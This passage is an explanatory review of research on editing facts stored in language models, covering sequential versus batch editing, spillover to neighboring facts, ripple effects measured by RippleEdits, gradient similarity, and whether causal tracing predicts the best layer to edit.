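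Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that it also matters whether edits are made in sequence or all together. They tried 10,000 edits each way on a Llama 3 chat model with eight billion weights. In sequence, both MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, which also tries to protect old facts, failed after about 2,000 edits. Fewer edits succeeded, and the model got much worse at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Editing all the facts together still worked at 10,000.

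Sequential and batch editing differ much as sequential and interleaved training do in McCloskey and Cohen's addition network. Batch editing computes a single change to W that fits all the new keys and values, along with a sample of old ones, as well as possible. Liu and colleagues derived a way to reach the same weights one edit at a time. Their method keeps a running sum computed from all the keys so far and uses it to adjust the whole matrix with each new edit. The result is identical to batch editing in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can build up in practice.

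They also calculated an upper limit on how large the weights could become. If each edit is computed without regard to the earlier ones, it can change the weights by about as much as the first did, so the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit is also constrained to preserve the earlier ones, the size of the nth change shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the limit grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches only about 9.8 after 10,000 terms. For the batch solution, the limit does not grow with the number of edits.

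This kind of interference still requires overlap, since edits with a p of 0 would not change each other's values, whatever their order. But overlap does not make collapse inevitable, because editing the same facts in a batch did much less harm than the sequential edits that made the model collapse.

Some of the collapse may also have little to do with overlap between particular facts. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the directions with the largest singular values, along which a weight matrix has its strongest effects. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions as the models' general abilities declined. When the researchers protected the directions, the models kept much more of their general ability, even in tests with up to 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing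 for Language Models* (2026), which multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to them, also reports well-preserved general abilities over long series of edits.

As with fine-tuning, a model whose general abilities collapse after editing may still store facts that it can no longer output, so the collapse is weak evidence that the edits overwrote any particular fact.

Comparing early edits with recent ones can help separate these possibilities. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for models that process both images and text. Every method it tested got worse as edits accumulated, with a sharp drop by the 50th edit. For three methods that change the model's own weights, the most recent quarter of edits scored much better than the earliest quarter, which is what forgetting would produce. WISE, which puts edits in a separate memory,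 scored about equally badly on both quarters. Its edits seem to have interfered with one another without the oldest being affected most.

### Edits in unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent spillover by restricting each edit to directions in which the keys for other facts have no component. They looked for these directions using the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. As in Gradient Projection Memory, a change to W that acts only along such directions cannot alter W's output for any of those keys.

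This guarantee is only approximate in practice. A layer has far fewer dimensions than there are keys, and the keys nearly always have some component in every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore treated a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, was at most 0.01. The guarantee also does not cover facts whose keys were missing from the sample.

They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of the edits succeeded, compared with 66% for MEMIT, and the model's general abilities held up through 3,000 edits. They also tested neighboring facts, which concern a similar subject and originally had the same answer. If an edit changes the country Paris is in, a neighboring fact might be that Marseille is in France. The table gives the share of these facts for which the model preferred the true answer to the one the edit inserted. Random guessing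 would score 50%.

| Model | Before editing | After MEMIT | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.5% | 60.5% | 66.4% |

AlphaEdit reduced the spillover, but a good deal remained. Spillover to neighboring facts is unsurprising because their keys are likely to resemble the edited ones, so changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect most facts may still affect these neighbors.

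Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates and spillover, then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. By 5,000 edits, all four preferred the new answer to the old one only 48% to 49% of the time, about chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98% and Llama 3 8B at 69%. The drop could mean that the unused directions had filled up, but that wouldn't predict the recoveries. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or an artifact of the evaluation.

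AlphaEdit also failed on two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 normalizes the output of each feed-forward block before passing it on, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this distorts the edit. So knowing how one matrix responds to its keys may not be enough to predict the model's answers.

### When a change ought to spread

An edit that changed one answer and nothing else would usually leave a model with inconsistent facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes all the facts it should and no others. In one example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

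| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is also Nicholas Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince, include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
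| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to calculate the weight changes. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had stated correctly before the edit. Scores averaged over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%. Aliases were the easiest criterion, with at least 87% correct in every setting.

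Logical consequences were much harder, especially for popular subjects. After editing with ROME, GPT-J got 54% of them right for randomly chosen subjects but less than 6% for popular ones. A popular subject probably has more stored facts that depend on the edited one, so more have to change.

The same edits also disturbed facts that should not have changed. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 38% on relation specificity and 27% on logical generalization. An edit to Prince's siblings could therefore leave the model wrong about both his mother and the siblings' own families.

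Many related facts with missing ripples did change after an edit, but not to what they should have been. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers after ROME edits in each of three models, and only 21% to 27% were the original answers. In 31% to 45% of cases the model gave no real answer, for example by continuing with "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong or irrelevant one. The share of unchanged answers among missing ripples would be somewhat higher if the sample included questions from the last two criteria, because the original answer to those questions is correct and so can't appear among the wrong answers.

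Cohen and colleagues got better results with a simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". On a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The models could evidently infer many of the new fact's consequences when it was in the prompt.

The difference may arise partly because ROME attaches the new value to a key that comes from the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the edited layer may never receive the key for Prince, because the model may identify him only in later layers. Aliases would avoid this problem if the model recognizes "Prince Roger Nelson" as Prince before the edited layer.

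Training can also give a new fact more connections. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that presents new facts in stories and trains the model on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The model reasoned better with the new facts than it did after other editing methods. After it learned five batches in succession, its performance on earlier batches had declined only modestly.

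### Which related facts change?

If the effect of an edit depends on overlap, the facts that change with it should be those with similar gradients. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. For each pair of facts, they calculated

gradient similarity = cosine of the angle between the gradient for the edited fact and the gradient for the related fact.

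The gradients are of the probability of the original correct answer. The researchers edited the first fact with ROME or MEMIT, then measured how far the model had shifted toward the correct new answer for the second. The correlation between this shift and gradient similarity was as high as 0.85.

That figure may overstate how precisely the measure predicts ripples, because the results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A large difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within each one. Qin and colleagues also did not manipulate the similarity, so they could not show that it causes the ripples.

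In one model, an edit changed the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The model then wrongly completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" too. The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so an edit that made "Syria" more likely after one also made it more likely after the other.

A second failure, which they call over-rippling, occurred when they asked the model what language DiCaprio speaks. It tended to repeat "Syria" rather than give the consistent answer, "Arabic". On this question, the gradient for "Syria" was much more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

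Qin and colleagues found the opposite problem with Baichuan, a model trained in Chinese and English. When they edited a fact in one language, the model often failed to use it in the other, and the gradients for the fact in the two languages were nearly at right angles. They summarize all three failures as cases of low similarity, but the first two came from high similarity with the wrong answer or sentence.

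Gradient similarity did not predict what happened to facts that should have stayed the same, which makes it less useful for explaining spillover. However, Yang and colleagues found that a related measure often predicted forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) also traces unwanted side effects to correlations between facts inside the model, which can differ from the connections people would draw.

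### Too separate, or not separate enough?

Spillover suggests that facts are not separate enough, because editing one also changes unrelated ones. Missing ripples seem to suggest the opposite, since facts that should follow from the edit don't change. Both can be true of the same model if the overlaps between its facts don't match the logical connections between them. For example, Bukovsky's native language doesn't depend on Mayakovsky's, but the two keys overlap almost completely in the first layer. An actor's language often depends on his nationality, yet "Arabic" may have less in common with the edit than "Syria" does.

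This complicates using editing to test Ramsey and colleagues' claim about whether one stored item can change alone. A model that changes DiCaprio's nationality but not his language comes closer to changing one item alone than most people would, since they would probably reconsider a few other things after learning his new nationality. But in many of the cases where a related fact failed to update, the model gave a wrong or empty answer, so not all of these cases show one fact changing alone.

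An edit can also succeed without replacing the stored fact. It may add something that determines the model's answers to one kind of question, while the original fact remains elsewhere and still influences other answers. Whether this happens depends partly on where the model originally stored the fact.

### Editing a fact where it does not seem to be

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and found that many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. For each fact, they applied ROME at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

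Tracing results barely helped predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to 0. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they measured success on paraphrases and neighboring facts, or when they used another model, another set of facts and other editing methods.

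They then tried editing tasks that were more like tracing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In the closest match, they added noise to the subject's name, as in tracing, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

One interpretation, suggested by Hase and colleagues, is that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so. An edit at one layer could then override what the model has gathered at others. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. But, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, swapping layers in a Transformer can badly damage it, so the layers are not generally interchangeable.

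These side effects also suggest that tracing and editing identify different things. Tracing finds activations that carry information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing finds weights that can change the answer. Information can pass through a layer that did not store it, and changing one layer can affect an answer that depends on knowledge in another.

Tracing may also be too unstable to identify a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which rewording a prompt changed the layer that tracing identified. For the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is, tracing identified layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but if such shifts are common, tracing one prompt could not reliably predict the best layer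 to edit, even if each fact had a definite location.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows where a model stores anything. They studied a general tendency to answer truthfully, not single facts, in a model with 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. With the original intervention method, changing these heads worked much better than changing 16 random ones.

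Wang and Veitch then searched for the best intervention on each set of heads. The random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that could each control the behavior alone. None of the five had stood out in the probing. If several places can each control a behavior completely, success at one of them is little evidence that the model stores the behavior there.

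The same caution applies to single facts. ROME can change an answer at almost any layer, so its success shows that ROME can change that answer separately from others, but not that the edited weights held the original fact or that the edit removed it. If the original fact survived, that could also explain why some related answers in RippleEdits didn't change when they should have, particularly in the 20 to 25% of failures where the model still gave its old answer.
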